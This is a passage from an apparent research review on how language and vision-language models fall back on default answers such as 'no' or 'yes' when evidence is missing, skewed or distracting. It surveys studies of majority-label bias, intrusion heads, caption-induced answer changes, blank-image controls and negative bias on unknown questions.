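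The order of the examples can also reverse the answer. With the labels "ancient" and "modern", Llama 3 and both LLaDA models collapsed to "ancient" when the examples alternated. When all the "ancient" examples came first and all the "modern" ones last, all five models collapsed to "modern". Both prompts had equal numbers of "ancient" and "modern" examples.

Copying the most recent label would explain that reversal, but not the results from shuffled examples. The shuffled prompt with eight examples ended with two "ancient" examples, and Llama 3 and Qwen3.5 still collapsed to "modern". In some alternating prompts, adding an example shifted the preference away from that example's label. With true/false, Llama 3 strongly preferred "true" when the prompt had an even number of examples and ended with "false". With one more "true" example at the end, the preference almost disappeared. Guo and Yuan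 do not explain this pattern.

For other pairs, the order made no difference. All five models favored "circle" over "square" in every order, and iLLaDA and Qwen3.5 always favored "unsafe" over "safe".

Guo and Yuan then tried to repair the collapse by subtracting a shared offset, the average log-odds over the test sentences, from the log-odds of every sentence. This restored a balanced mix of answers in all 45 combinations that had collapsed with eight examples, and restored accuracy in 36 of them.

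The 45 out of 45 is weak evidence of understanding, because subtracting the average centres the scores on zero, which tends to put about half on each side whether or not the model understood anything. The 36 are more informative. In those cases, the log-odds were higher for sentences where the first label was correct, so the evidence had reached the output but was too weak to overcome the shared preference. In the other nine, Guo and Yuan found no information about the sentence left in the scores.

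Guo and Yuan also tested a different offset, which shows how much of that preference exists without a real sentence. They kept the examples, replaced the sentence with a placeholder such as "N/A", and subtracted the resulting log-odds. This repaired 16 of the 45, while subtracting each sentence's own log-odds without examples repaired only 4. The label prior often favors the same label as the bias, but it is usually too small to explain all of it. Some of the rest must arise when the model processes the examples and the sentence together.

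### When the prompt's examples are skewed

Majority-label bias is the easiest of these effects to demonstrate because researchers can choose the examples in the prompt. When Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-3 more positive than negative reviews, it answered "positive" too often. But the order of the examples could outweigh the majority. When the prompt had three positive examples followed by one negative one, GPT-3 answered "negative" nearly 90% of the time.

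Gupta and colleagues tested five open models, with 7 to 40 billion parameters, on 11 mixes of examples ranging from all "no" to all "yes". The models answered BoolQ questions without the accompanying passages, so they had to rely on what they had learned in training. Larger models mostly maintained their performance except at the extremes, and a task instruction in the prompt helped most when the examples were all or nearly all the same.

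They measured robustness by how many of the 11 mixes kept a model close to its best F1 score. A model that always answered "yes" would have the same score for all 11 mixes and count as perfectly robust. The result therefore shows that performance was stable, but not that the models had no constant preference.

Later studies also found that skewed examples shift models' answers. In *BiasICL* (2025), models that read medical images predicted a diagnosis more often as its share of the examples grew, and the increase was mostly close to linear. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) found a weaker effect in the larger and instruction-tuned models of the open Salamandra family. That finding covers only bias from the labels in the prompt. *Beyond Performance* (2024) tested ten models on 279 tasks and found that label bias in general persisted in larger models, after instruction tuning and with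 examples in the prompt.

### What the counts can explain

GPT-3's topic labels give some evidence that models favor words that are common in their pretraining text, but there is little evidence that word frequency explains a bias toward "yes" or "no". If it did, a model should favor the same answer on every topic, but the answer favored by the models that Bhatt and Ivanova tested changed with the questions. Word frequency also did no better than chance in Guo and Yuan's small test. The bias could still come from pretraining if models learn associations between the words of a question and its likely answer, which a count of single words would miss.

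The evidence that answer frequencies in fine-tuning data matter is stronger in one respect: Kang and colleagues changed those frequencies, and the models' guesses changed accordingly. It is unknown whether this explains the fallback answer of any general-purpose chat model. The explanation probably differs between models, since OLMo already answered "no" constantly before fine-tuning, while LLaDA's collapse to "true" appeared after it.

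Models do favor the label that is most common among the examples in a prompt, but this majority-label bias cannot explain a constant answer when the examples are balanced or absent. A user who asks about a missing lease usually gives no examples.

The model's own label prior predicts the direction of its bias better than word frequency does. But the prior doesn't explain why training made the model favor "no" in the first place. OLMo would be a good model for studying this, because its developers publish the training data. Researchers could count how often "yes" and "no" follow questions on different topics in that data, then check whether those counts predict the model's answers when the evidence is missing.

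## Irrelevant and distracting input

Input that lacks the evidence to answer a question usually still contains other text. A search tool may return the wrong lease, or the right lease among pages of building rules. Given irrelevant material, a model can keep the answer it would have given without it, return to its fallback answer, or give a new answer based on something in the material. Only a return to the fallback is collapse to a prior, but the answer alone often doesn't show which of these happened.

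Suppose a model's prior contributes 0.69 towards "no" and a lease clause contributes 2 towards "yes", so the model answers "yes" by 1.31. Adding the building rules could change the answer to "no" by 0.19 in two ways. The rules might weaken the clause's contribution to 0.5, so that the model falls back on its prior. Or the clause might keep its full weight while a line in the rules, such as "No bicycles in the hallway", adds 1.5 towards "no". Replacing that line with one that pulls towards "yes" would distinguish the two cases, because only a model that follows the distractor would switch to "yes".

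### How an irrelevant sentence weakens the right answer

Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, put different texts in front of unfinished sentences and measured how the logit of the correct next word changed. They used five open base models of up to about eight billion parameters. The table shows their example, "The capital of Germany is", where the correct next word is "Berlin".

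| Class of context | Text placed first | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
|---|---|---|
| Golden (gives the answer) | "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
| Related (another country) | "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
| Random | "Calculator." | −0.2 |
| Irrelevant | "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
| Irrelevant, longer | "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | −2.3 |
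| Counterfactual | "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |

The longer sentence about computers reduced support for "Berlin" almost as much as a sentence naming the wrong capital. But a lower logit doesn't necessarily change the answer, because the logits of competing words can fall too. Across many such questions, a short unrelated statement lowered the correct word's logit in Llama-3.1-8B by 1.45 on average, but reduced the word's lead over its closest competitor by only 0.28. An unrelated paragraph of about 100 tokens reduced the lead by 1.20. In Qwen2.5-7B, the short statement slightly increased the lead.

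To find where the support was lost, Kukreja and colleagues traced the effect of the irrelevant text through the network. The information stored at the word "Germany" was still there, and the attention heads that pick out an answer of the right kind gave almost no attention to the irrelevant text. The loss appeared in a few other heads, which they call intrusion heads. They scored each head by multiplying its attention to the irrelevant text by the drop in its direct contribution to the correct word, then averaging over the examples.

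When irrelevant text is present, the intrusion heads move some of their attention weight onto it. The information they copy from this text promotes words such as "Computers" but has almost no direct effect on "Berlin". "Berlin" loses support mainly because the heads copy less from the question.

At the last position, Kukreja and colleagues then stopped about ten of these heads, roughly 1% of the total, from attending to the added text. The blocked weight goes to the remaining tokens, so a head that had put 40% of its weight on the irrelevant text would multiply its weight on the other tokens by about 1.67 (1/0.6). On four mathematics and reading tests, this restored between 49% and 63% of the accuracy lost to the distractors. Replacing the whole vector at the last position in one layer with its counterpart from a run without distractors restored 98% on average.

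These interventions are causal evidence that much of the damage passes through the last position, and a large part of it through a small set of heads. They are limited as remedies because the replacement needs a second run with the irrelevant text already removed, and the masking needs someone to mark which part of the input is context.

The measurements track the loss of support for the correct answer, but not which answer replaces it. If a yes/no question and its evidence supported an answer less strongly, the model would stay closer to its prior, which would be the start of a return to the fallback answer. Accuracy on PubMedQA, one of the four tests, cannot show whether distracted models fall back on one of its three labels ("yes", "no" and "maybe"). Comparing how often models choose each label before and after adding the irrelevant abstracts could show this.

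### The pull of words already in the input

Irrelevant text can also directly raise the score of a wrong answer. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, found that a token gets a higher logit if it has already appeared in the prompt, even if it is a random word. They call this contextual entrainment, and it is a case of following the distractor. It seems partly separate from the loss of support for the right answer, since none of the 20 heads with the highest intrusion scores in Kukreja and colleagues' study were associated with entrainment.

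Entrainment could affect yes/no answers whenever a document contains one of the label words. For example, building rules full of phrases such as "no smoking" might push a model towards answering "no" to every question about the lease. This would look like label collapse, but the document's wording would be the cause. Niu and colleagues did not test this case.

Goyal, Das and colleagues (2026) present *ENTRAP-VL*, a test set for studying the same effect in models that read both text and images. Of its 1,500 handmade items, 800 pair a question about an image with added text, and 700 pair a question in text with an added image. They have not yet reported results for any model.

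Text added to an image can concern something associated with the scene or something unrelated, and it can be true, false of this scene but possible elsewhere, or false everywhere. For example, if the picture shows a doormat with the word "welcome", a caption saying that the mat reads "departure" is false but could be true of another mat. A caption saying that the mat makes anyone who steps on it lighter is false of every mat. Comparing a model's answers with each caption would show whether false text can lead it to contradict what is visible, and whether the text has to be plausible to do so.

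Each short distractor in *ENTRAP-VL* names a specific wrong answer. If a model asked about birds in a picture answers "drones" only after the text mentions drones, the text is the likely cause. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, which may also be the answer the model gives by default. A yes/no version would therefore need some distractors that suggest "yes" and others that suggest "no".

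### Images with irrelevant captions

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Moground*, measured how often an irrelevant caption makes a model abandon a correct answer. Each MoGround question has four options, and its answer is available from either the image or the text, but not both. They kept an image question only if a strong model answered it correctly with the image, failed with the caption alone, and succeeded with both. These checks removed about three quarters of the candidate questions.

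Zhou and colleagues had seven open models with two to eight billion parameters answer from the image alone, then added the caption. With the caption, the models changed between 3.4% and 13.6% of their correct answers to wrong ones. On a set of captions that a person had written to steer models towards a wrong option, the open models changed 27.4% of their correct answers on average, and the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 changed 9.1% and 11.7%.

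A caption is more likely to change an answer when the model's margin without the caption is small. The margin is the logit of the correct option minus the highest logit among the wrong options. Zhou and colleagues report that it predicts which answers change with an AUROC of 0.87 on their main set and 0.92 on a set built from existing benchmarks. AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen answer that changed had a smaller margin than a randomly chosen one that did not, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. This fits Huang's results on moral dilemmas, where a label preference mattered most when the model did not strongly favor any option.

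Models also changed more answers when they were less accurate with the image alone. Across 70 combinations of model, subject and type of input, the share of changed answers was roughly 27 minus 0.26 times the accuracy (both in percent), or about 14% at 50% accuracy and 4% at 90%. Lowering image resolution raised the share of changed answers within each model, so differences between models do not explain the whole relationship.

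A small margin shows that an answer is easy to change, but not what it will change to. To find where in the network the change happens, Zhou and colleagues converted the vectors in each layer into probabilities for the four options. The probabilities stayed near 25% until a layer between 45% and 89% of the way through the network. On the questions where the caption changed the answer, the model then settled on the wrong option, and the probability of the correct one fell below 25%.

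Zhou and colleagues use "caption-induced" answer to mean whichever wrong option the model chose with the caption present. The name suggests that the models followed the distractor, and part of the evidence for this is that fewer answers changed when the researchers replaced the caption with another caption, shuffled words or filler of the same length. The caption's content therefore matters, but in some cases the wrong option could be the letter the model favors when unsure. Counting how often the new answer was the option the caption suggested would measure the caption's influence more directly.

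Telling the models that the caption might be irrelevant did not help. On two of the three test sets, it increased the number of changed answers by 10% and 4%. Asking for reasoning before the answer increased that number on all three, by 20% to 158%. Fine-tuning on examples with missing or misleading captions reduced the number of changed answers by 29% to 51%.

### Yes/no questions with blank or mismatched images

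*System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) measures bias as the model's share of "yes" answers minus the share of questions whose correct answer is "yes". When the images carry no evidence, researchers can instead compare the model's share of "yes" answers across different kinds of such images.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation*, tested seven models on three sets of medical questions. They kept each question but removed its image, or replaced the image with a black square or a random medical image from the same set. The table gives averages over the 21 combinations of model and question set. Confidence is the larger of the probabilities for "yes" and "no".

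| Input | "Yes" answers | Accuracy | Confidence | Same answer as with the real image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real image | 48.7% | 76.2% | 87.1% | 100% |
| No image | 49.6% | 54.4% | 79.0% | 60.4% |
| Black image | 30.4% | 54.0% | 79.4% | 57.3% |
| Random medical image | 29.4% | 56.0% | 90.1% | 61.9% |

Removing the image left the average share of "yes" unchanged, but the share moved by 13.1 percentage points in a typical combination, so some models must have moved towards "yes" and others towards "no". With a random medical image, the typical change was 19.3 points. The average fell by the same amount, so almost every combination must have moved towards "no".

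The higher share of "no" with random images may come from the model following the distractor rather than from a prior. A random scan shows a different patient and lacks most findings that a question might mention. A model that reads the wrong scan carefully would answer "no" often and with confidence, which fits the 90.1%. A black image shows no patient, so the shift towards "no" there is better evidence of a fallback, although "no" is also a reasonable answer if the question is taken to ask whether the black image itself shows a fracture.

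Without the right image, the models kept 57% to 62% of their original answers. Wu and colleagues stress this agreement, but it is only a modest sign that the models answer from the question alone, because two unrelated sets of answers with these shares of "yes" would agree about half the time. It is clearer that the models' confidence stayed high, near 79%, even when there was nothing to see. High confidence therefore does not show that a model has used the image.

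Lotfinia and colleagues tested whether models were giving a fallback answer or responding to the wrong X-ray. They replaced each X-ray with one from another patient for which the correct answer was either the same or the opposite. Three models that read the images changed 48% to 54% of their correct answers after an opposite-answer swap and 22% to 26% after a same-answer swap. The difference shows that they partly followed the new X-ray. LLaVA-Med-7B, which always answers "yes", changed none after either swap.

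Mistral-Small-4-119B, by contrast, changed 15.0% of its correct answers when the X-ray was swapped for one with the opposite answer and 13.6% when it was swapped for one with the same answer, so it reacted to the change of image but hardly to the finding in question. It answered "yes" to 1.6% of the questions without an X-ray and to only 8.4% with the real one, which is close to label collapse even though the input contained the evidence.

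Lotfinia and colleagues also found a bias towards "yes" in a classifier that takes X-rays but no text as input. It answered "yes" to 76.6% of the questions when the image was noise and to 84.0% when it showed a cat. *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task* (2025) reports a similar tendency in a model that had to decide whether a statement followed from an image. When the image was black, the model's accuracy was at chance, and it often described imaginary details that supported the statement. The statement itself may have been the distractor, since it was the only description of a scene in the input.

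A fallback answer can raise a model's score. *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation* (2026) tested 62 models on whether a quantity stays the same when its appearance changes. Models that did better with real images also tended to lean more strongly towards "the same" when the images were empty (a correlation of 0.58). Some of their success may therefore have come from an existing bias towards that answer.

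*To See or To Please* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal vectors of nine models. In every model, the classifier for the best layer distinguished blank images from real ones with at least 99% accuracy, so these answers do not result from a failure to encode the difference. The result does not show that the models use this information when they choose an answer.

Models can also change their answers when the image changes, without declining to answer. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered questions about 500 images, then answered each question again with a wrong image of a similar kind. Its answer differed in 86.8% of cases, but it switched to declining in only 1.0%. Additional training raised the rate of switching to declining to 56.0%. The test compared the wording of the answers, so some answers counted as different may have had the same meaning.

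### When the question is missing

The options in a multiple-choice test often give the answer away, so a model that doesn't see the question may still have more than its prior to go on. In *Does Question Really Matter?*, Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave 17 open base models only the options from six tests. Qwen2-72B chose the correct option for 48.8% of the questions in MMLU, where random guessing would get 25%. On HellaSwag, which asks for the best continuation of a text, InternLM-2.5-7B scored 74.9% without the text and 89.2% with it.

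Shuffling the options hardly changed these scores, so a preference for certain positions does not explain them. To test whether the correct options were simply popular phrases, Cao and colleagues kept them but replaced the wrong options with wrong options from other questions. Qwen2-72B's score on MMLU fell to 35.3%, which was still above chance. Popular phrases may therefore explain part of the effect, but most of the advantage depended on the original set of options.

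Cao and colleagues think the main cause is that models saw the test questions in training. After they trained Llama 2 7B on 15 MMLU subjects, its score without the questions rose from 30.8% to 63.1% on those subjects and from 27.7% to 36.5% on 15 others. This shows that memorized questions can have this effect, but not that they caused the original scores, because replacing the wrong options also removes other clues.

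One such clue is what the options have in common. If they are "London", "Tokyo", "Washington" and "Beijing", a model can guess that the question was about a capital city. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) asked models to reconstruct the missing question and then answer it. They examined 43 cases in which Llama 2 wrote a question that the options could answer and used it to choose the correct option. In 42% of these cases, the reconstructed question meant the same as the original. With only the options, the four models they tested beat always choosing the most common letter in 11 of 12 comparisons.

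When Balepur and colleagues kept the question but left the options blank or made all four identical, scores fell to about the level of that constant strategy. They conclude that there is no strong evidence of memorization. Their test would detect a model that had memorized the correct letter for a question, but not one that recognizes a familiar set of options. Their result is therefore compatible with that of Cao and colleagues, who propose the second kind of memory.

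Another approach keeps the options but swaps in an unrelated question. Shen and Kejriwal (2022) call this the Wrong-Question probe in *Understanding Prior Bias and Choice Paralysis in Transformer-based Language Representation Models*. They measure how often the model still chooses the option that was correct for the original question. A rate above chance means the options contain clues, but a rate at chance does not rule out label collapse.

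In yes/no tests, the options are the same every time, so they cannot reveal the answer. Cao and colleagues found scores close to chance in subjects where the options were alike, such as "true" and "false". The clues are in the question instead, as when a medical model answers that a finding is present because the question names it.

### Building a valid no-evidence control

A reliable control gives a model the same input for two items with opposite correct answers. *Beyond Correct Answers* (2026) uses pairs of images that share a two-option question but have different answers. When a gray picture replaces both images, the two requests are identical, so a model that answers deterministically gets exactly one of them right. Its accuracy must be 50%, regardless of its prior or any clues in the question. The share of each label shows which answer the model falls back on, because nothing in the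 input can favor the correct one.

This works only if refusals and unreadable answers have their own category. In the same study, GPT-4o scored 65.6% with real images and 50% with gray ones. Without an image, it never answered in the required format and scored 0%. Real images therefore appear to add 65.6 percentage points compared with no image but only 15.6 compared with gray images, although the model's ability is the same in both comparisons.

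Abstentions can also be mistaken for knowledge. In *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, four OLMo models answered reading questions without the passages and could reply "unanswerable". They were right on 2% to 6% of the questions in SQuAD 1.1 but on 52% to 56% in SQuAD 2.0, which contains many questions that its passages do not answer. The models probably often replied "unanswerable", which happened to be the expected answer to those questions.

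A model can also respond differently to a blank image than to a missing one. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026) reports that SmolVLM, a small model choosing driving actions, made the same choice for a gray rectangle as for the real road in 90.3% of cases, but in only 9.7% when it was given no image. The study also repeated identical requests to measure how much answers vary when the input stays the same. Kimi K3 gave a different answer 79% of the time, so a changed answer from that model is weak evidence that the image mattered.

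A researcher could write two versions of the lease that differ only in whether the tenant may sublet, then remove the lease from both requests. Other requests could replace it with a blank page or a recipe of the same length. Another tenant's lease would be a poor substitute because the model could answer from any subletting clause it contains. Repeating each request would show whether the model's answers are stable.

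## Yes/no questions the model lacks the knowledge to answer

It is harder to establish that a model never learned a fact than that a document, such as a lease, is missing from its prompt. The only way to find out is to ask the model, and the bias under study may already affect its reply. Song and colleagues dealt with this by sorting questions according to whether each model had the relevant knowledge, then comparing how often models answered "no" in each group. They concluded that models use "no" as a shortcut when they lack the answer.

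### Known, wrongly known and unknown

The study used questions from seven data sets and four models from 2024: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o. Song and colleagues sorted the questions separately for each model, because GPT-4o may have knowledge that Mistral lacks.

Three of the data sets contain yes/no questions. If the model were asked these directly, a preference for "no" could distort the sorting, so GPT-4o first turned each question into a statement and its negation. The model then reasoned step by step, without a passage to read, and chose the statement, the negation or "I don't know". It did this three times with the options in different orders, and Song and colleagues kept the question only if the model made the same choice each time.

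The other four data sets have short written answers. The model answered in its own words or replied "Unanswerable", and GPT-4o judged whether the answer was right. In both kinds of data set, a question counted as "known" for a model that answered it correctly, "wrongly known" for one that answered it incorrectly, and "unknown" for one that abstained.

The models then answered every question in two formats. One question from Song and colleagues is about the nationality of the performer of "When The Stars Go Blue", who is American. GPT-4o supplied the wrong answer "Norwegian". In the yes/no format, the models answered whether the performer is Norwegian, and in the other they chose between "Norwegian" and "Other than Norwegian". Other questions used the right answer instead, so "yes" was correct about half the time in the short-answer data sets.

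The two formats separate two kinds of bias. A model that answers "no" when asked whether 1 + 1 equals 2 might have the sum wrong, which would be a meaning-level bias, or it might favor the word "no", which Song and colleagues call a format-level bias. A meaning-level bias should lead the model to reject the claim in both formats, while a format-level bias should lead it to reject the claim more often when rejecting means writing "no".

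### The negative bias score

For each format, Song and colleagues calculate the accuracy gap with its sign reversed (Δ), so a positive value means a lean towards "no". The negative bias score is half the difference between the two formats:

NBS = ½ (Δ_yes/no − Δ_statements)

On the MuSiQue questions that Llama did not know, its gap was 0.819 in the yes/no format and −0.204 when it chose between statements. The score is half the difference between these gaps, or 0.51. If a set is balanced and every response is readable, the score equals the rise in the share of negative answers. For these questions, that share rose from about 40% when Llama chose between statements to about 91% when it answered yes or no.

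The subtraction removes the effect of reasonable expectations about the subject. Someone who has never heard of a performer should doubt that she is Norwegian, because most performers are not, but this doubt applies equally in both formats. A model can have a positive score even if it leans towards "yes". On the unknown questions from PubMedQA, a biomedical data set, GPT-4o leaned towards "yes" in both formats, with gaps of −0.23 and −0.53, but its score was +0.15.

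The table shows the average score over the seven data sets, calculated from the gaps that Song and colleagues print.

| Model | Known | Wrongly known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.08 | −0.05 | −0.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.21 |

Song and colleagues report a positive score on unknown questions in 85.7% of the 28 combinations of model and data set. That would be 24 combinations, but only 23 of the printed gaps are positive. Four of the five exceptions are Mistral's. The count alone is weak evidence, because the score is also positive in 22 of the 28 combinations for questions the models knew. However, the score is highest on unknown questions for all four models.

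In one case, the bias amounts to label collapse. Qwen's yes/no gap was 0.971 on the 1,579 MuSiQue questions it did not know, which means it answered "no" to about 99% of them.

The score does not follow model size. Llama, Qwen and Mistral each have between seven and eight billion parameters, yet their averages on unknown questions range from −0.04 to 0.40, and the much larger GPT-4o falls within that range. Four models are too few to rule out a trend, but something other than size must explain the differences among the three smaller models.

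### Passages, abstention options and reasoning

Song and colleagues then varied the prompt. The table gives the average negative bias score on unknown questions, again calculated from the printed gaps.

| Model | Question only | With the passage | With an abstention option | With step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.28 | 0.10 | −0.01 | 0.41 |
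| Mistral 7B | −0.04 | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.24 |

Supplying the relevant passage lowered the bias score for every model except Mistral, which had almost no bias to begin with. Some bias remained, as Qwen's yes/no gap on these questions fell from 0.83 without the passage to 0.41 with it.

Song, Yu and Yoon (2024), in *Large Language Models are Skeptics*, found that models wrongly reject statements even when given the evidence. They gave models a passage and a statement that the answer to a question was "yes" or that it was "no". GPT-4 called 26% of the true statements false but only 18% of the false statements true. For the older ChatGPT model, the figures were 47% and 22%. ChatGPT sometimes rejected both statements about the same question, such as whether quartz could be useful to humans if there were no oxygen.

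In the 2025 study, models could abstain by replying "Unanswerable". This option reduced the score for Llama, Qwen and GPT-4o. The negative attention score also fell for Llama and Qwen, but it rose for Mistral. The next table shows which yes/no answers turned into abstentions. The first two columns of figures are for unknown questions whose true answer is "yes", and the last two are for correct answers to known questions.

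| Model | Unknown: "yes" answers lost | Unknown: "no" answers lost | Known: correct "yes" lost | Known: correct "no" lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.7% | 78.5% | 7.4% | 25.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30.1% | 93.8% | 8.9% | 59.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 13.6% | 41.2% | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4o | 33.6% | 61.7% | 3.2% | 7.2% |

On the unknown questions, the option mostly removed "no" answers, which were all wrong in this group. It also removed correct "no" answers to questions the models knew, including 60% of Qwen's. Qwen had few "no" answers left, so its score near zero doesn't show that it had learned to judge the unknown questions evenly. On known questions, the option moved Qwen's yes/no gap from 0.34 to −0.25, turning a lean towards "no" into a lean towards "yes".

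The study's overall performance measure, a weighted F1 score, does not reflect this drawback because it excludes abstentions. Qwen's F1 score on known yes/no questions rose from 0.73 to 0.81 when the model could abstain, even though a user who needed the missing answers would have been worse off.

Step-by-step reasoning raised the score for three models, and Song and colleagues conclude that it tends to amplify the bias. The gaps for each format are more mixed. The yes/no gap grew from 0.06 to 0.33 for Mistral and from 0.27 to 0.42 for GPT-4o. Qwen's shrank slightly, from 0.83 to 0.79, and its score rose only because its lean disappeared in the format with two statements. These models reasoned because the prompt contained "Let's think step by step". In Huang's tests of newer models with built-in reasoning, more reasoning reduced the largest yes/no biases on moral dilemmas.

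The simplest change was to print "(A) Yes (B) No" after the question and have the model choose an option. For every model except Mistral, this usually reduced the lean towards "no" and improved the F1 score compared with the plain yes/no format. In the main comparison, the choice between "Norwegian" and "Other than Norwegian" changes both the options the model sees and how it answers, since it no longer has to write "no". With "(A) Yes (B) No", the content of the options stays the same, so part of the lean must depend on how the model gives its answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also lost its lean towards "no" when it answered Huang's questions with letters.

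### Does "no" stand for "I don't know"?

According to the shortcut explanation, lacking the relevant knowledge itself pushes a model towards "no". Song and colleagues print a reasoning trace that shows how this could happen. They asked GPT-4o whether the author of *Elizabeth and After* attended the University of Toronto. GPT-4o correctly said "yes" when it answered directly. When it reasoned first, it identified the author as Matt Cohen, wrote that there was no widely available information that he had attended, and answered "no", treating the lack of evidence as evidence against the claim.

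In the 2024 study, GPT-4 showed a similar pattern when it extracted facts from the passage and rewrote the question before judging a statement. It called 45% of true statements false, up from 26% without these steps, and accepted 10% of false statements, down from 18%, so it was answering "false" more often in general. Song and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 often extracted nothing or remarked that there was no information related to the question. They leave the cause open, but the shortcut would produce more "false" answers after such a loss of information.

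A fixed preference for "no" would also produce the shift towards abstention, so the shift is not strong evidence that the model was using "no" to mean "I don't know". Suppose the preference adds 2 to the log-odds of "no". The model then answers "no" whenever its evidence for either answer is weaker than that. If it abstains where its evidence is weakest, the abstentions will mostly replace "no" answers.

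A fixed preference would also explain why the bias grows on questions the model doesn't know the answer to, as it did on Huang's moral dilemmas when a model didn't clearly favor one option.

However, a preference of constant strength does not easily explain Llama's answers to questions from HotpotQA, another of the short-answer data sets. On the questions it knew, Llama was wrong about 30% of the time in the yes/no format, and its errors were split almost evenly between "yes" and "no". On those it did not know, about 80% of its answers were "no". A constant preference should have tilted the errors on known questions as well, unless those errors came from strong but false associations. This is better evidence for the shortcut than the abstention figures, although Qwen leaned towards "no" even on the HotpotQA questions it knew.

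The abstention option also removed more negative choices than positive ones when the models chose between two statements instead of answering yes or no. On unknown questions whose true answer was positive, it removed 60% of Qwen's negative choices and 18% of its positive ones. For GPT-4o, the figures were 63% and 34%, almost the same as in the yes/no format. The negative statements did not contain the word "no", which suggests that the asymmetry is partly due to their meaning.

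Models may also be biased when they choose between two statements. When Llama lacked the answer, it chose the positive option more often on all four short-answer data sets. This may be because the positive option is more specific ("Norwegian" rather than "Other than Norwegian") or because it comes first, as it does in both examples that Song and colleagues print. If they kept that order throughout, a bias toward the first option would raise the negative bias score even if the model had no bias against "yes".

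The log-odds could distinguish a fixed preference from a shortcut in which ignorance pushes the model towards "no". If the preference is fixed, the midpoint between the average log-odds on "yes" items and on "no" items should be about the same for known and unknown questions. If the model uses the shortcut, it should move towards "no" on unknown questions. Three of the four models are open, so researchers could measure this directly.

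Song and colleagues did not study how the bias arises in training, and neither result would explain it. The blind-guess hypothesis would account for the shortcut if most of the unfamiliar yes/no examples in fine-tuning had the answer "no".

### How the sorting could create part of the pattern

In this study, a question is "unknown" if the model abstained under a particular prompt, so the label depends on the model's willingness to abstain as well as its knowledge. On StrategyQA, one of the yes/no data sets, GPT-4o had the most known questions (1,588) and the most unknown questions (138). Llama had 863 known questions and only 32 unknown. Llama probably guessed where GPT-4o abstained, rather than knowing more of the facts, and its guesses fell into the known and wrongly known groups.

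The wording of a prompt can greatly change how often a model abstains. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) asked models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a stated threshold. With the original prompt, Gemma 3 27B abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. Of 20 paraphrases of the prompt, 13 made it abstain more than 80% of the time at a threshold of 100%. A different sorting prompt could therefore have moved many questions between the groups.

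Keeping only consistent answers also changes the sample. For StrategyQA, 1,123 questions remained for Llama and 1,925 for GPT-4o. The discarded questions include those where the model's answer depended on the order of the options, and these are probably among the questions it was least sure of. For PubMedQA, Song and colleagues filled up the unknown group with questions that the model called "Unanswerable" without reasoning first, so the questions in that group did not all meet the same criterion.

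In the yes/no data sets, choosing between two statements is almost the same task as the one used to sort questions into known, wrongly known and unknown. Models therefore scored close to 100% on known questions and close to 0% on many of the wrongly known ones, which left little room for a gap between positive and negative items. On unknown questions, the gap could take almost any value, so the groups are hard to compare. The four short-answer data sets have less of this problem, and on those alone the average bias score is still higher for unknown than for known questions in every model.

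Asking a model directly whether it knows something would be worse for this purpose. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) prompts the model to return "Yes" if it knows the answer and "No" if it doesn't or is uncertain. A model that prefers the word "no" would appear to know less than it does. Because "no" means "I don't know" in this prompt, the prompt could also reinforce the association that the shortcut explanation proposes.

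### Newer models and the "Unknown" option

Studies of newer models have focused more on abstention than on the choice between "yes" and "no". *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite on logic problems that listed some facts and asked whether a conclusion was true or false. The facts always determined the answer, and half of the conclusions were true.

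When the prompt also allowed "Unknown", the models gave that answer for 34.5% of the problems, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points on average. They answered "Unknown" 85.1% of the time on separate problems that were undecidable, so they partly distinguished undecidable problems from decidable ones. The option had little effect on questions with four other answers, where no model chose it more than 7.4% of the time on any test.

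Ling and colleagues then told the models to choose between true and false on the problems where they had abstained. About 66% of these answers were correct. Guessing would give 50%, so the researchers estimate that the models could determine the answer without guessing in at least 32% of the cases. This estimate may be too high for the first attempt, because the follow-up prompt also told the models that the problem could be solved and that they should pay more attention. On one of the two test sets, GPT-5.4-nano was right only 52.5% of the time.

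In another test, Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with a random word such as "Cerulean", and the models chose it almost as often. The researchers conclude that an extra option triggers abstention, whatever the option means. But the instruction was still to decide whether the conclusion was "true, false, or undetermined", so a model could have matched "Cerulean" to "undetermined". A prompt without that phrase would be a fairer test.

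When the models had to explain their abstentions, they attributed at least 94.6% of them to the problem being unanswerable, not to their own difficulty with it. This matters for the sorting by Song and colleagues, because "Unanswerable" may not reliably indicate missing knowledge. Instruction tuning increased abstention in the smaller Gemma 4 models but made little difference in the two larger ones, so size may affect abstention more than it affected the lean towards "no".

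These results do not test the shortcut directly, because the problems supplied the necessary facts and Ling and colleagues do not report whether the abstentions replaced "false" more often than "true". They also warn that a partner company hosted the commercial models, which performed very differently from the public versions.
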